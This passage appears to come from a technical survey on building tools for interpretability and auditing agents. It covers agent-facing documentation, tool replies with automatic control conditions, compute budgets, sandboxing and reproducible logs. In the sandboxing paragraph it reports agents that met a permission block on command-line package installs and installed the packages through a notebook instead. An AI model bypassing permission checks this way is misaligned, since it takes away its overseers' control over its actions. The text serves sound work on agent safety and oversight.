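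*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave auditors in Petri different background material, such as a codebase or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, and found that this material can affect the audit's results. A fair test of an interpretability tool would therefore give the same background material to agents with the tool and agents without it.

### Documentation for agents

Toolmakers have started writing documentation specifically for agents. In January 2026, NNsight (2026) released an agent guide of about 1,800 lines, along with 3,800 lines on the library's internals. A later version of the guide has 1,933 lines and is 62.5 KB, or roughly 16,000 tokens, so an agent can read all of it before starting. NDIF also offers skills, sets of instructions that Claude Code or Codex can load for a particular kind of task.

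Many older descriptions of nnsight, including its paper, explain a system of proxies that has since been abandoned, so current documentation matters. NDIF recommends Context7, a service that gives agents up-to-date documentation. The nnsight package page also lists common errors with their causes and remedies. For instance, a `NameError` normally suggests a misspelled variable, but after an open-ended generation loop in nnsight, it means that the library skipped the line that defines the variable. An agent without this information might try several times to fix the error by renaming variables.

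An agent will also copy any mistakes in the documentation, such as the apparent one in the nnsight guide's attention example, which would run without an error. The January release added library tests for debugging, remote execution and the vLLM mode, but these don't check whether an agent can use the library correctly from the guide. Goodfire has released a set of tasks that comes closer to this, covering circuits, neurons and probes for agents with notebooks. It calls the tasks useful for direction but not a formal benchmark. A simple addition would be the final-layer patching check from the previous section, since its correct result is known.

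The vLLM-Lens developers found that coding agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals, so they included a short technical overview in their announcement. They also say that agents can add new hooks to the plug-in relatively easily. Both can be true because a new hook can reuse the plug-in's code for working out which rows belong to which request. An agent that had to write that code itself could mix up two requests without getting an error.

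Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, includes Claude Code workflows for tasks such as writing an evaluation report, checking agents' transcripts and fixing a failing test. Seer, an open-source library, helps researchers build environments for interpretability agents and equip them with new techniques. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire has turned its own research platform, Silico, into a commercial product that costs $1,000 a month.

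### What a tool for agents should return

Neither harnesses nor interpretability libraries yet offer an agent everything it needs in one call. Suppose the agent asks to steer the target with the honesty vector on 200 questions. A well-designed tool might return something like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "layer": 15, "strength": 4, "questions": 200,
  "false_answers": {
    "unsteered": 0.60,
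    "honesty_vector": 0.41,
    "random_vectors_lowest": 0.53,
    "random_vectors_highest": 0.66
  },
  "mmlu_change": -0.01,
  "gpu_seconds_used": 95, "gpu_seconds_left": 3505,
  "activations": "runs/0412/layer15.safetensors",
  "vector_sha256": "9f2c..."
}
```

The reply is short and contains no tensors. Written out as text, a single activation from Llama 3.1 8B would take about 20,000 tokens, nearly as many as an AuditBench agent could write in a whole investigation, and the agent couldn't learn much from reading it. The agent's code can load the activations from the file path if needed. AuditBench's SAE tool already shortens its output by dropping token positions where the features have no common theme, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw outputs were too long and noisy for agents. Even a filtered list can be long. Karvonen and colleagues' SAE tool could return 15 features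 at each of 32 positions, or 480 descriptions per call.

The tool runs the control conditions whether or not the agent asks for them. It tests 19 random vectors as well as the honesty vector and the unsteered model, so one call produces 4,200 replies plus the MMLU answers. For probes, it could hold back some of the labeled answers and reveal only the final accuracy on them. AuditBench's steering tool returns a normal response next to each steered one, but that comparison wasn't enough to stop agents from believing false confessions. If an unrelated vector had produced similar confessions, the agents would have had a reason to doubt them. The general tools still lack automatic controls like these, which would probably prevent more false findings than a longer guide.

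Most limits on these agents don't measure GPU compute. AuditBench limits the agent's tokens, and HyVE allows five attempts to run code at each stage and three rounds of hypotheses per component. In *How to train your model organism*, using a white-box tool takes up two of the agent's turns. If a full patching map and attribution patching use the same amount of an agent's budget, the agent has no reason to try attribution patching first, even though it takes less compute. Showing the agent a compute estimate before each call would help.

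The agent's code should also run separately from the model. Goodfire saw agents hit a permission block when installing packages through the command line, then install them through the notebook, where the block didn't apply. HyVE runs generated code in a sandboxed subprocess against a model that is already loaded. NDIF keeps the model on its own servers and restricts which Python modules users' code can import there. With vLLM-Lens, an agent can request activations and steering through ordinary model calls, without running any code on the GPU machine. The plug-in's short list of options helps here by limiting what the agent can do, unless the agent is also allowed to edit the plug-in.

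Separation also has a scientific purpose, because an agent that can read the target's training files, or a folder name that mentions the planted behavior, may solve an audit without studying the model.

Finally, others must be able to repeat the intervention. The hash in the reply identifies the exact vector, but the log also needs the prompt's token IDs, the software versions and the code that ran. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study of monitors for tool-using agents, offers a useful example of part of this by labeling every stored activation with its origin. One label is for activations from the exact text the target had before its decision, and another is for those from a prompt the researchers rebuilt from saved fields. An agent that comes back to old activations could then tell which ones might differ from those in the original run.

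The record should also include failed and incomplete experiments, which Khan and colleagues recommend keeping visible to human reviewers. With a full record, a reviewer can see that the agent tried 128 settings before it reported one, and can check that the ablation in the report appears in the code.
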